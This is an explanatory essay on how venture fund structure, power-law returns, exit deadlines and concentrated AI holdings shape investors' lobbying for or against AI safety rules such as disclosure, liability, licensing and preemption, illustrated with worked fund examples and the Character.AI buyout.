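# Venture capital portfolios and investor lobbying on AI safety rules

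## How a venture fund works and which AI rules its investors fight over

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in return for shares, hoping that a few of the companies will grow very large. In recent years, the firms that manage this money have become influential in AI politics. Some, most visibly the California firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaign against AI safety rules, which are legal duties on AI developers meant to prevent severe harm. Others invest in similar companies but stay silent, and a few have backed some rules.

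One explanation for the split is that investors' positions depend on what their funds own rather than on who runs them. Venture funds make most of their gains on a few winners and have to return money by a deadline, and many now hold much of their value in a handful of AI companies. If those features drive an investor's politics, anyone who knows what a fund owns should be able to guess its managers' position on a bill before they announce it.

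### One fund from start to finish

A venture fund is a limited partnership with a fixed life. The venture firm is the general partner (GP), which picks and manages the investments. The limited partners (LPs), including pension funds, university endowments, wealthy families and sovereign wealth funds, supply nearly all the money and have no say in daily decisions. The term is usually ten years, with optional extensions of a year or two, according to the *2026 Yearbook* (2026) of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's US trade group.

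The median venture GP commits 1.7% of its fund's capital, according to Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025* (2025), which draws on some 2,000 private funds that Carta administers. In a $100 million fund, that is $1.7 million, and the LPs promise the other $98.3 million. The GP "calls" the money in instalments, mostly over the first three to five years, as it finds companies to buy into. An LP that misses a call can forfeit what it already owns in the fund. In most of the recent fund generations that Carta tracks, the median fund had invested about 80% of its capital after nearly four years. GPs usually hold back part of the money to buy more shares in the companies that do well.

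Meanwhile, the GP collects a management fee, typically 2% of the committed money each year, whether or not the investments do well. That is $2 million a year for this fund and $20 million for a $1 billion fund. The fee covers salaries, offices, travel and lawyers, and a firm that wants its own policy staff has to pay them from the fee or from its partners' profits.

The fund earns its return through exits, the sales and stock market listings that turn shares into cash. Suppose the exits bring in $300 million. The LPs first get back their $100 million, then a preferred return of typically 8% a year. After that, the GP takes its carried interest, or carry, usually 20% of the profits. In NVCA's worked example of this case, the GP gets about $40 million and the LPs about $260 million. The GP's share is 20% of the whole $200 million profit, not just of the part above the 8% return, because fund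 agreements commonly let the GP catch up once the LPs have received their preferred return. If the fund had lost money, the GP would have earned no carry, but it would have kept its fees and lost only its own $1.7 million.

Most of that $300 million would probably come from one or two companies. Investors call this pattern power-law returns, although the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman (2024) notes in *Adventure Capital* that it is a regularity investors have observed, not a strict law. The fund can lose no more on a failed company than the GP paid for its shares, while an outlier can return many times its cost and determine the whole fund's result. GPs therefore look for startups that could become enormous and accept that many of the rest will fail, whereas a private equity firm typically tries to improve the performance of every company it owns.

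The deadline also affects which startups a fund backs. Pollman points out that a startup has to grow fast enough to reach a sale or a listing within roughly the fund's term, which rules out many sound businesses that would take longer. In practice the deadline is flexible. NVCA describes extensions as routine now and quotes one LP with money in funds that are 15 to 20 years old. A GP can also sell its shares privately to another investor, or move a promising company into a new vehicle and let the LPs choose between cash and a stake in that vehicle. The biggest firms have the most flexibility because many of them have registered as investment advisers, a legal status that lets them buy into companies very late and keep the shares long after a listing, as PitchBook's Kyle Stanford (2025) explains in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*.

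People who argue about venture politics often call a firm "concentrated", which can mean several things. Holding concentration is how much of a fund's value lies in its few largest companies. Sector exposure is the share of a firm's capital in AI. Share of the stakes is one firm's fraction of the whole industry's gain or loss from a rule. A small fund with sixty young AI startups has complete sector exposure, low holding concentration and a negligible share of the stakes. A giant firm that also invests in biotech and defence has lower sector exposure, but an AI rule may cost it more than it costs a hundred small funds combined.

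### How far venture capital depends on AI

AI companies took 10.1% of the money in US venture deals in 2015 and 65.4% in 2025, according to NVCA. PitchBook (2026), the data company that compiles the industry's figures, put AI's share at 86% of $412.7 billion for the first half of 2026. The newest figures, from NVCA (2026), put it at 82.7% of $515.8 billion through September, the highest annual share in the series. Subtracting the half-year figures from the nine-month ones suggests that AI took around 70% of the money in the third quarter, but this is a rough estimate because PitchBook revises earlier quarters as it learns of more deals.

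These percentages are a poor guide to any one investor's interests, partly because the label "AI" is broad. PitchBook's list of the most valuable private companies tags the payments company Stripe and the corporate-card company Ramp as AI businesses, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. A law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would cover Anthropic and OpenAI but might not cover Stripe.

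The other difficulty is that much of the money does not come from venture funds. Corporate investors joined only 21.1% of deals in the first half of 2026, but those deals made up 82.6% of the total value. That figure includes what other investors paid in the same deals, so it overstates what corporations paid. A better guide is NVCA's estimate that between a quarter and a third of the money invested in 2025 came directly from corporations, hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and endowments outside the venture industry. The largest deals rely most on this outside money. Four of them raised $77.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and Stanford writes that much of the capital came from Big Tech companies. Some of the money also returns to the investor, as when a cloud company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the cloud company's computers. NVCA cites industry estimates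 that up to 30% of AI deal value involves this kind of arrangement.

A typical venture fund is much smaller than the market total suggests. The median fund that closed in the first half of 2026 had $10.8 million, against an average of $188.1 million, according to PitchBook. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round during the same months. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, in a column for PitchBook, sees venture firms dividing into two kinds of business. Some hold large positions in a few frontier AI companies and have come to resemble financiers of private infrastructure. Others spread smaller sums over many early-stage startups that build on AI. Both are heavily exposed to AI, but only the first group owns much of the companies that most AI safety bills are aimed at.

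### What the rules would do to a portfolio company

Lawmakers have proposed AI rules of very different weight, and an investor can accept one kind while fighting another.

Disclosure rules are the lightest. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A company covered by such a law pays for some staff time and faces legal risk if it departs from what it has published, but it can still choose when to release its product.

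The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses. The tests cost money, but a company that raises billions worries more about a bad result close to a launch, because it then has to fix the model or explain why it released it anyway.

Liability rules, by contrast, impose their largest costs after harm occurs. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers for harm under the principles of product liability. Most companies would pay little beyond insurance and legal advice, but a company whose product caused a disaster might owe more than it is worth. Liability can also extend to companies that build on someone else's model. A startup that builds a medical assistant this way may be sued along with the model's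 developer, so a GP with no stake in a frontier developer still has reason to read the bill closely.

Licensing, or approval before release, lets an official refuse to allow a product's release. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Hawley proposed it in their 2023 framework for AI legislation, under which developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent oversight body. Delay or possible refusal would matter much more to an investor than the application fee, because either could hold back the one product on which a fund's result depends. Bills often combine these types of rule. For example, SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 after a long fight, included both safety testing and liability.

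Unlike the other measures, preemption determines which government may regulate AI. In 2025 the Senate dropped a plan for a multiyear moratorium on state AI laws, and President Trump then issued an executive order to discourage those he considered onerous. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress in 2026, would set federal guardrails and temporarily suspend state AI laws. NVCA wants a single federal standard in place of what it calls "a patchwork of incompatible frameworks".

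The effect of preemption on a portfolio company depends on the federal rule that comes with it. If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, developers would have fewer duties than they have now, while a strict national law would add duties for a company in a state without AI rules. Support for preemption is therefore weak evidence that an investor opposes safety rules as such. The evidence is stronger when the investor also resists every serious proposal for the federal standard.

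### What the public record reveals

Investors press their views through several channels, and US law makes each of them visible to a different degree.

Organisations that employ lobbyists in Washington, and the lobbying firms they hire, file quarterly reports with Congress. Each report lists the client, the lobbyists, the bills or subjects they discussed, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and a rounded total of money. It does not have to state whether the client was for or against a bill, or how much of the total went to each bill. A firm that lists an AI bill next to a tax bill and reports $300,000 might have spent almost all of it on the tax bill. Much influence also goes unreported. A partner who occasionally phones a senator is not a lobbyist under federal law, which applies the term only to people who spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying.

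California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to list the bills they tried to influence and the sums they paid, but not which side they took. Colorado also asks for the client's position, which makes its records unusually useful for comparing investors.

Open letters, by contrast, state a position, often with reasons and a list of names, but don't show how much money is involved. An investor who signs risks very little beyond the goodwill of people who disagree, so a long list of signatures shows how widely a view is shared but not how hard anyone will work for it. A missing name doesn't prove much either, because the investor may disagree, may not have heard of the letter, or may prefer to contact the governor's office directly.

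Election spending is disclosed in more detail. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It reports its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission, including which candidate each advertisement supports or opposes. The public knows from these reports that Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, the AI industry's best-known super PAC. However, the advertisements need not mention AI, and a donor may share only some of a committee's aims.

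Nonprofits are the least transparent channel. Advocacy groups and trade associations file annual tax returns that show their total income, spending and grants, but they generally do not have to name their donors publicly. When such a group gives to a super PAC, the commission's records may show only the group's name. The returns also often appear long after the vote or election the money was meant to influence. Even when a trade association's leadership is public, it can be hard to tell which members shaped its positions. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz chairs NVCA's board for 2025–2026, and partners from Bessemer, Lightspeed, Menlo and many smaller firms also sit on it, but outsiders cannot tell from the association's position on preemption which of them asked for it and which went along.

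These gaps matter because an investor's position on a rule doesn't determine how much it spends on lobbying. Two firms with the same share of their capital in AI may dislike an approval rule equally. The larger one has more to lose and more fee income to spend on lobbyists, while the smaller one can leave the work to others and still benefit if the bill fails. Portfolio data might then predict spending quite well but opposition poorly. The data could also predict opposition better than spending, if nearly all investors with AI holdings opposed a rule but only a few with strong convictions or political ambitions paid to fight it. In both cases, a study that counts lobbying dollars would wrongly record opponents that don't lobby as indifferent.

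## What power-law returns predict about safety rules

If one or two companies produce most of a fund's gains, its general partner has much more to fear from a rule that might hold those companies back than from one that adds a little to every company's costs. Power-law returns should therefore help predict which rules venture investors will oppose. Because almost every venture fund has such returns, they are less useful for predicting who will lobby.

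### How few investments make the money

The best-known figures come from Horsley Bridge, a limited partner that has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. It shared anonymous results with Chris Dixon, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) reported that about 6% of the investments, which received 4.5% of the money, generated about 60% of the returns.

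Dixon also compared good funds with great ones. The average "home run", an investment that returned more than ten times its cost, returned about 20 times its cost in a good fund and almost 70 times in a great one. The great funds also lost money on a larger share of their investments. But a high failure rate isn't in itself a mark of skill, since the worst funds' investments often lost money too.

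The finding about failures is less certain than the one about winners. Chen reports in *Why startups are hard* that funds returning two to three times their money lose money on about the same share of investments as funds returning more than five times. The best GPs don't seem to succeed by avoiding failures. In the top funds, according to Chen, the biggest startups generated 90% of the returns.

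The pattern dates back to the start of the industry. Pollman recounts in *Adventure Capital* that American Research & Development, a Boston firm founded in 1946, made most of its gains over a quarter-century from one company, Digital Equipment Corporation. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) also found a "fairly extreme" power law among early-stage investments. The winners mattered so much that an investor who bought a piece of every early-stage deal would have beaten roughly three-quarters of funds.

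### Why investors may push founders toward risk

Economists and legal scholars have long described venture investors as monitors. In this account, which the finance scholar William Sahlman developed in 1990, a GP worries that founders know more about their startup than the GP does and may waste the money once they have it. The GP therefore pays founders mainly in shares, releases the money in stages and takes a seat on the board. If the founders perform badly, the GP may replace them. Some of these scholars worried that founders paid in shares would gamble, and expected the investors on the board to restrain them. On this view, venture investors would do some of a regulator's work, because they would have the power and a financial reason to stop reckless behaviour.

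Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, argue that venture investors usually push startups to take more risk. Because returns follow a power law, a GP needs an outlier and so wants every company to try for enormous growth, even if the attempt makes failure more likely. The GP can tolerate many failures because the fund owns shares in many startups, and its LPs are even less exposed because venture capital is a small part of what they own. Carry strengthens the GP's preference for risk because, like a stock option, it offers a share of profits without a share of losses, so it becomes more valuable as results become more variable.

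Unlike the investor, a founder has most of their wealth and career tied up in one company, so they may prefer a modest but likely success to a small chance of a huge one. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors overcome this reluctance to take risks through an unwritten bargain, and they illustrate it with a startup that needs $20 million. A cautious strategy would make the company worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, with equal probability, for an average of $33 million. A risky strategy would make it worth nothing half the time, $50 million a quarter of the time and $150 million a quarter of the time, for an average of $50 million.

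If the investors hold ordinary shares, a risk-averse founder in this example chooses the cautious strategy, which always pays something. But venture investors normally buy preferred stock, which entitles them to get their money back before the founder receives anything. When the company is worth $12 million or $20 million, the investors take it all. The cautious strategy no longer guarantees the founder a payout, so the founder now prefers the risky one. Investors can make the risk easier to accept by letting the founder sell some shares early, promising not to install a new chief executive, or finding the founder another job if the company fails.

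The historical evidence fits this theory but doesn't prove it. In 2002, venture investors controlled 37.3% of startup boards after the first large funding round. By 2017, they controlled 10.1%. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40% of founders who ran their companies lost the job within 40 months. Among startups that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had replaced the founder within four years. But investors might have stopped monitoring because they were competing for founders, or because cheap cloud computing let them make many small bets and give each less attention. Broughman and Wansley accept that these changes played a part.

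A lawsuit over Good Technology, a mobile-security company, offers more direct evidence of investors' willingness to take risks. In March 2015 the board turned down an $825 million offer because it expected a stock market listing to value the company at $1 billion or more. Poor results forced the company to postpone the listing. One venture investor on the board still refused to sell for less than $1.5 billion, even though the company was running out of cash. The company sold for $425 million that September, of which ordinary shareholders received only $40 million. These shareholders sued, and the judge found evidence that the directors' financial interests had made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary". The parties settled for $52 million before trial.

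The risks can be legal as well as financial. Broughman and Wansley describe startups that sell a product they know is illegal, or arguably illegal, hoping its popularity will force a change in the law. Uber defied taxi regulations and Airbnb ignored limits on short-term rentals. Both asked their users to pressure officials, and many local governments rewrote their rules. At the end of their first day of trading, Uber was worth about $76 billion and Airbnb about $101 billion. Aereo, which let customers watch broadcast television online, tried something similar and went bankrupt within months of losing in the Supreme Court in 2014. A fund that had backed all three would have done extremely well.

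Broughman and Wansley write about how startups behave, not how their investors lobby, and they can't observe what GPs tell founders in private. Still, an investor who profits when a company breaks a rule would usually profit more if the rule didn't exist. Their account also suggests that investors should find licensing especially threatening. Uber could build a large base of loyal customers before regulators caught up. An AI developer that needs approval before release can't use customers as a political force in the same way, because its product doesn't have any yet.

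### One fund and three rules

A simple example shows how much the type of rule matters. Suppose a fund invests $20 million in each of 25 companies, or $500 million in all. Each company independently has a 4% chance of returning $1 billion to the fund, a 30% chance of returning $40 million, and a 66% chance of returning nothing. On average, the fund gets one outlier worth $1 billion and 7.5 modest successes worth $300 million together, so its expected proceeds are $1.3 billion.

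These odds are roughly realistic. Levine (2020), in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think*, cites data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures in which 65% of investment rounds returned less than they cost and 4% returned more than ten times their cost. But the example overstates the size of the winners, because each outlier returns 50 times its cost.

The first of three possible rules makes every modest success worth 10% less, perhaps because compliance takes up staff time. The second makes every outlier worth 10% less. The third lowers each company's chance of becoming an outlier from 4% to 3%, as a licensing rule might if it kept some products off the market. For simplicity, the GP's carry is 20% of whatever the fund makes above $500 million, with no fees or preferred return.

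| | Expected proceeds | Chance of at least one outlier | Expected carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | $1,300 million | 64% | $174 million |
| Modest successes worth 10% less | $1,270 million | 64% | $170 million |
| Outliers worth 10% less | $1,200 million | 64% | $154 million |
| Outlier chance falls to 3% | $1,050 million | 53% | $128 million |

The first rule affects far more companies than the others, but it costs the fund only $30 million. The second costs $100 million, and the third costs $250 million even though it changes the outcome for only one company in a hundred.

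The GP has even less reason than the LPs to worry about modest successes. Without an outlier, the fund needs at least 13 of them to make any profit, which happens only about 2.5% of the time. Much of the loss from a rule that shrinks modest successes therefore comes in cases where the GP would have earned no carry anyway. The GP bears about 13% of the cost of the first rule, compared with 20% for the second.

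The option-like shape of carry matters less in this example than the outliers. If each of the 25 companies were certain to return $52 million, the fund would still receive $1.3 billion, and the GP would earn $160 million in carry. The risky portfolio raises the expected carry to $174 million, because the LPs absorb the losses when no outlier appears. That extra $14 million is less than the $20 million of carry the GP would lose if outliers were worth 10% less.

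These results depend on how much of the fund's proceeds come from outliers. In the 25-company fund, 50-fold winners supply more than three-quarters of the proceeds, so a 10% increase in the probability of such a winner raises the overall return from 2.6 times cost to 2.8 times. In a hypothetical portfolio from the CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment managers, these winners supply only about a fifth of the proceeds, so the same increase raises the return from about 2.6 times cost to 2.65 times. Dixon's 60% is between these two shares, closer to that of the 25-company fund.

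The predictions also depend heavily on what a GP believes a rule will do. Every tenth of a percentage point off the chance of an outlier costs this fund $25 million. A GP who thinks licensing would lower the chance from 4% to 3.9% should object to it about as much as to the rule that trims modest successes. A GP who expects the chance to fall to 3% should oppose licensing strongly. Nobody can measure such an effect before a bill passes, so two GPs with identical portfolios could reasonably disagree about it.

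### Who bears the cost of an accident

The example so far includes only a rule's cost to the fund. Safety rules exist because AI products may hurt other people. A venture fund pays for little of that harm because limited liability means shareholders don't owe a company's debts. If one of the 25 companies causes a disaster and goes bankrupt, the fund loses only the $20 million it invested, even if the damage comes to $20 billion.

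Suppose that releasing its product early would raise one company's chance of becoming an outlier from 4% to 5%, but would also create a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $20 billion of damage to outsiders. The fund's expected proceeds from the company would rise from $52 million to about $61 million, even after allowing for the accident. If the fund owned a tenth of the company, the shareholders together would gain about $94 million in expectation, less than half of the $200 million in expected damage to outsiders. A rule that blocked the early release would look like a financial loss to the GP, even though it would look well worth having to almost everyone else.

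Broughman and Wansley similarly conclude that some harms from startups appear only after the investors have sold their shares, and that others fall on outsiders because the company can't pay for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI companies likewise have weaker reasons to invest in safety when the harm is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace.

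Making developers liable for harm only partly solves this problem. Cristian Trout pointed out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that a company's liability is usually limited in practice to what it can pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion bill. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Those judgments were based on 2025 valuations and quickly became outdated. A bill that size is now much less likely to bankrupt Anthropic, because it raised $65 billion in a 2026 funding round.

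Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, had previously seen developers' inability to pay as the industry's main problem but changed position in the 2025 article. Trout doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The race for market share seemed to matter more. If that is right, limited liability gives investors little financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but removing it wouldn't necessarily make the companies careful.

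Limited liability also protects a fund less once an outlier has emerged. A GP who paid $20 million for shares now worth $1 billion still can't lose more than the shares, but losing them would ruin the fund. That GP has strong reasons to want the company to avoid a disaster and to fear a law that lets victims claim against the company's assets. A GP with 25 unproven startups has less to lose from either.

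### When a GP should welcome a rule

A rule can also increase a fund's expected proceeds, most obviously by raising its competitors' costs. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models companies that build products on the same AI model and compete for customers. The model deals with everyday failures such as bad advice or offensive output, not catastrophes, but its account of competition applies more widely. When there are two companies, the first one's output is

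(2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ)),

where c₁ is its own cost per unit, c₂ is its rival's cost, and γ runs from 0 to 1 according to how similar the two products are. Profit is proportional to the square of output. A company therefore earns less when its own costs rise and more when its rival's costs rise, and the second effect is stronger when the products are close substitutes.

Suppose γ is 0.8 and both companies' costs are 0.5, half the highest price any customer would pay. A rule that raises both companies' costs by a tenth reduces the first company's profit by 19%. If the rule applies only to the first company, its profit falls by 31%. If it applies only to the rival, the first company's profit rises by 14%. An investor could therefore oppose a safety rule that covers every developer but support an almost identical one that covers only the largest.

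The power law weakens this argument for investors who hope their startups will become giants. A rule that exempts small companies costs the 25-company fund nothing at first. But $1 billion of the fund's $1.3 billion in expected proceeds comes from cases in which a company grows enormously, and by then the exemption may no longer apply. A size threshold should therefore offer little reassurance to a GP who backs would-be rivals to OpenAI. It can offer more to a GP whose startups build medical or legal tools on other companies' models, because those startups could become very valuable without training a frontier model.

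Startups that build on someone else's AI model may even gain from safety requirements on its developer. In Tsoy's main model, the companies that use the AI model pay for accidents, while the developer decides how much to spend on making it safe before selling access. The developer may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it gets only part of the benefit of that spending. A moderate safety requirement on the developer could therefore raise the industry's combined profit. But Tsoy finds that strict requirements reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

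A rule can also help by reassuring customers. Trout notes that unreliable AI systems have been slow to win business in high-stakes work such as core banking. If a testing requirement persuaded banks or hospitals to buy, it could make outliers more likely. In the 25-company fund, a rule that reduced the value of each outlier by 10% would not lower the fund's expected return if it also raised the chance of an outlier from 4% to about 4.4%. Because of the power law, a small increase in that chance affects the fund as much as a small decrease.

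Developers already have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, so a rule about those faults may add little. But Trout argues that preventing rare catastrophes gives a company no reliable advantage over its competitors, since customers can't easily see the benefit. An investor who supports a rule because it would help sales is therefore more likely to want reliability standards than safeguards against rare catastrophes.

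The strongest financial reason for an investor to support catastrophe prevention is that one company's accident could hurt all the others. Trout warns that an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. Owning many AI startups gives little protection against such an event. Broughman and Wansley likewise note that GPs can spread the risk of any one startup failing but remain exposed to shocks that hit the whole venture industry.

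Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident that would halve the proceeds from all 25 companies. This risk lowers the fund's expected proceeds by $65 million. A rule that removed it would be worth having if it cost the fund $30 million, as the rule that trims modest successes does, but not if it cost $100 million. Investors would benefit from the rule whether or not they had supported it, so even a GP who wants it may leave others to get it passed.

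### Why the power law cannot explain disagreement among venture firms

This helps distinguish venture investors from people with other kinds of financial stakes. An insurer, for example, collects a fixed premium, so it gains nothing if the company it insures becomes an outlier success but may lose a great deal if that company causes a disaster. Trout includes lobbying for stricter regulation among the ways insurers reduce their losses. A venture fund is in almost the reverse position, with large gains from success and a limited loss from harm, so it is unsurprising if the two disagree about the same bill.

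The power law can't explain why one venture firm campaigns against a rule while another supports it or stays silent, because both depend on outliers. Differences in how strongly they depend on outliers don't seem to explain much either. *Power Laws in Venture*, a Reaction Wheel essay on the mathematics of venture returns, compares estimates of the exponent that describes how quickly very large returns become rare. A lower exponent means more extreme winners. Most estimates for venture investments are fairly close to 2, compared with 2.9 for film income. The argument here requires only that a few winners dominate returns, even if the returns don't follow an exact power law.

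Within venture capital, the exponent varies with fund size. It is 1.68 for funds under $100 million, 2.27 for those between $500 million and $1 billion, and 1.89 for those above $1 billion. According to the essay's formula, the best of ten successful investments should return about 30 times its cost at an exponent of 1.68, but only about 6 times at 2.27. Some of the exponent estimates are based on little data and could be wrong by 0.1 or 0.2.

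The most visible opponent of AI safety rules is Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms. If dependence on outliers determined how hard investors fight these rules, the strongest opponents would be the smallest funds, which depend on outliers most. Small funds may lack the money to fight, but in that case firm size explains who campaigns, rather than dependence on outliers.

Venture firms may disagree about a safety rule because they own different companies, so that the rule threatens one firm's likely outlier and burdens competitors of another firm's companies. They may also expect different effects from the same rule. Two general partners can own exactly the same shares while one thinks licensing would barely change the odds of an outlier and the other thinks it would cut them by a quarter, so a list of their holdings would not explain their disagreement.

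## What fund timelines and concentrated holdings predict

All venture firms depend on outliers, but they differ in how soon they have to sell and in how much of the AI industry they own. These differences might explain disagreements among firms that power-law returns can't. A deadline to sell should make a general partner dislike delay and worry less about harm that comes late. Large holdings should make a firm more willing to pay for a lobbying campaign, because it keeps more of the benefit.

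### What a delay costs

If a general partner requires a return of 25% a year, $1 billion that arrives a year from now is worth $800 million today ($1 billion divided by 1.25). A rule that postpones a $1 billion exit by a year therefore costs $200 million in present value, even if the company sells for the same price. A three-month delay costs about $54 million, and a two-year delay costs $360 million. If the required return were only 10% a year, the one-year delay would cost $91 million.

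These figures hold only if the company gains no value during the wait. If its value grows by 10% and it sells for $1.1 billion, the one-year delay costs $120 million. If its value grows by 25%, the delay costs nothing. A developer that can't release its main product without a licence may hardly grow, whereas one that only postpones its stock market listing can keep winning customers.

Delay also hurts late investors more than early ones. Suppose an early investor expects to make ten times its money in seven years, a return of 39% a year. If the exit takes eight years, the return falls to 33% a year. An investor who buys shortly before a listing and hopes to double its money in two years expects 41% a year, and a one-year delay reduces that to 26%. When a fund bought its shares may therefore matter more than when its term ends.

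The GP's pay depends less on timing. Carry is based mainly on the size of the profit, so as long as the LPs have received their preferred return, a late exit can pay the GP as many dollars as an early one. But the delay still lowers the annual return the GP can show LPs when it asks them for more money.

### How long investors now wait

Venture investors already wait much longer for exits than they used to. Companies that listed in 2025 did so a median of 7.85 years after their first venture round, a record according to NVCA. A fund that joined such a round at the end of its third year would have been almost eleven years old at the listing. *The VC Convergence Era* (Huang, 2026) cites PitchBook data showing that the median time to exit for unicorns, startups worth at least $1 billion, rose from 6.1 years in 2016 to 9.2 years in 2025. If investors require a 25% annual return, waiting those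 three extra years roughly halves the present value of a fixed sum.

AI safety rules did not cause this slowdown. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) explains that many companies stayed private after 2021 because they could easily raise private money, probably at a higher valuation than an exit would have brought. GPs evidently tolerate a long wait while a company's value is rising. They should therefore object most to rules that stop a company from growing, and much less to rules that only change when it exits.

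Most investors are still waiting for an exit. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, while 992 unicorns were worth a combined $5.7 trillion, according to NVCA. But two of the three best-known US frontier developers reached the stock market that year. SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion in the first quarter and listed in June, raising $75 billion. Anthropic listed in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

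Barmann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* that OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing but then postponed it, probably until 2027. Falling AI share prices had deterred other companies too. By the time Anthropic listed, it was the only company left on a once-crowded autumn calendar of technology listings, according to *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026). Pejic (2026) argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that OpenAI is in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower price than in the previous round.

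If deadlines drive investors' politics, OpenAI's investors should now care more than Anthropic's about what Congress does in 2027. Those who bought at OpenAI's last private valuation of $852 billion would be the first to lose money if the company's value fell. Anthropic's early investors should gradually care less as they sell their shares, but investors who owned shares before a listing usually agree to hold most of them for several months afterward. Prices can fall in the meantime. According to PitchBook-NVCA, only three of the ten largest earlier US technology listings gained value in their first year.

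### The pressure to raise another fund

GPs usually raise a new fund every few years, long before the previous one has sold most of its companies, so they have to persuade LPs partly with estimates of what the unsold shares are worth. These estimates can change quickly. Anthropic's pre-money valuation rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months in 2026.

The next fund could easily matter more to a GP than the last one's exits. A GP who plans to raise money from LPs in the spring therefore has reason to fear a bill that lowers valuations in the winter, even if the bill later fails. Suppose the bad news reduces the next fund from $1 billion to $500 million. At a 2% management fee, the firm loses $10 million a year, or up to $100 million over ten years. If a rule instead delays a $1 billion exit by a year, at a cost of $200 million, the GP's 20% share of that cost is at most $40 million.

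However, LPs have become less willing to rely on estimates. NVCA reports that new commitments depend on how much cash a GP has already returned. In the third quarter of 2025, annual payments to LPs were 12.0% of the value of funds' holdings, compared with a long-run average of 17.8%. NVCA's yearbook also cites a 2020 study by Gornall and Strebulaev, who found that reported valuations overstate companies' fair value by about 50%. The usual method prices every share at the newest share price, although the newest shares often carry better terms.

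LPs who insist on cash give a GP more reason to resist anything that delays an exit, while those who accept paper values give it more reason to resist anything that frightens investors this year. Either way, the GP may be planning for the next two or three years rather than ten, so the risk of an accident five years away has little influence on its decisions.

### When harm comes after the sale

Once a fund has sold its shares for cash, it normally loses nothing if the company later causes harm. A general partner who expects to sell in two years therefore seems to have little financial reason to pay for safeguards against an accident five years from now.

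But buyers also look ahead. Suppose a company would be worth $1 billion if nothing went wrong, but there is a 10% chance that lawsuits will wipe it out after the sale. A buyer who knows this will pay only about $900 million. The sellers then bear the expected cost of the lawsuits, so they would gain from any safeguard that removed the risk for less than $100 million. If buyers foresaw every cost, a fund's deadline would give it no reason to neglect later harm to the company.

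The price a buyer offers does not fully reflect possible harm to outsiders, however, because limited liability protects the buyer just as it protected the fund. If the accident would do $20 billion of damage, the buyer still deducts only $100 million, a twentieth of the $2 billion in expected damage to outsiders.

Buyers also can't lower their offer for a danger they don't know about. The sellers of an AI company may have seen test results or complaints that the buyer hasn't. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a low price for all of them, which hurts the owners of good cars. A GP with an unusually safe company might therefore welcome a rule that made every developer publish its test results, because buyers would pay more for proven safety.

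Going public may further weaken buyers' scrutiny of a company. Index funds buy a company's shares because it belongs to an index, without studying its risks. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan notes in her column for PitchBook-NVCA that new rules let recently listed companies join indexes sooner. Other traders still examine the company, but index funds now account for more of the demand for its shares.

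The form of payment also affects investors' interest in safety. SpaceX agreed to buy the coding startup Cursor for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. Investors who receive those shares are exposed to anything that goes wrong at SpaceX, including at xAI, until they sell. If SpaceX had paid cash, their interest in its safety would have ended with the sale.

### How Character.AI's investors got out

Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, shows that investors can exit at a profit whether or not the company later fails. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2024 Google hired its two founders and many of its researchers and licensed its technology. Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024) reported that the deal also bought out the venture investors at a valuation of around $2.5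 billion.

Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models* quotes The Information's report that the investors received about $88 a share, some 2.5 times the price in the 2023 round. If everyone who invested in that round sold at this price, their $150 million became about $375 million in less than two years. That profit was quick but modest by venture standards, since one or two such investments would not determine the result of a large fund. One of the investors, the venture firm Homebrew, published a note of thanks, *Congrats to Character.ai on its Agreement With Google* (2024).

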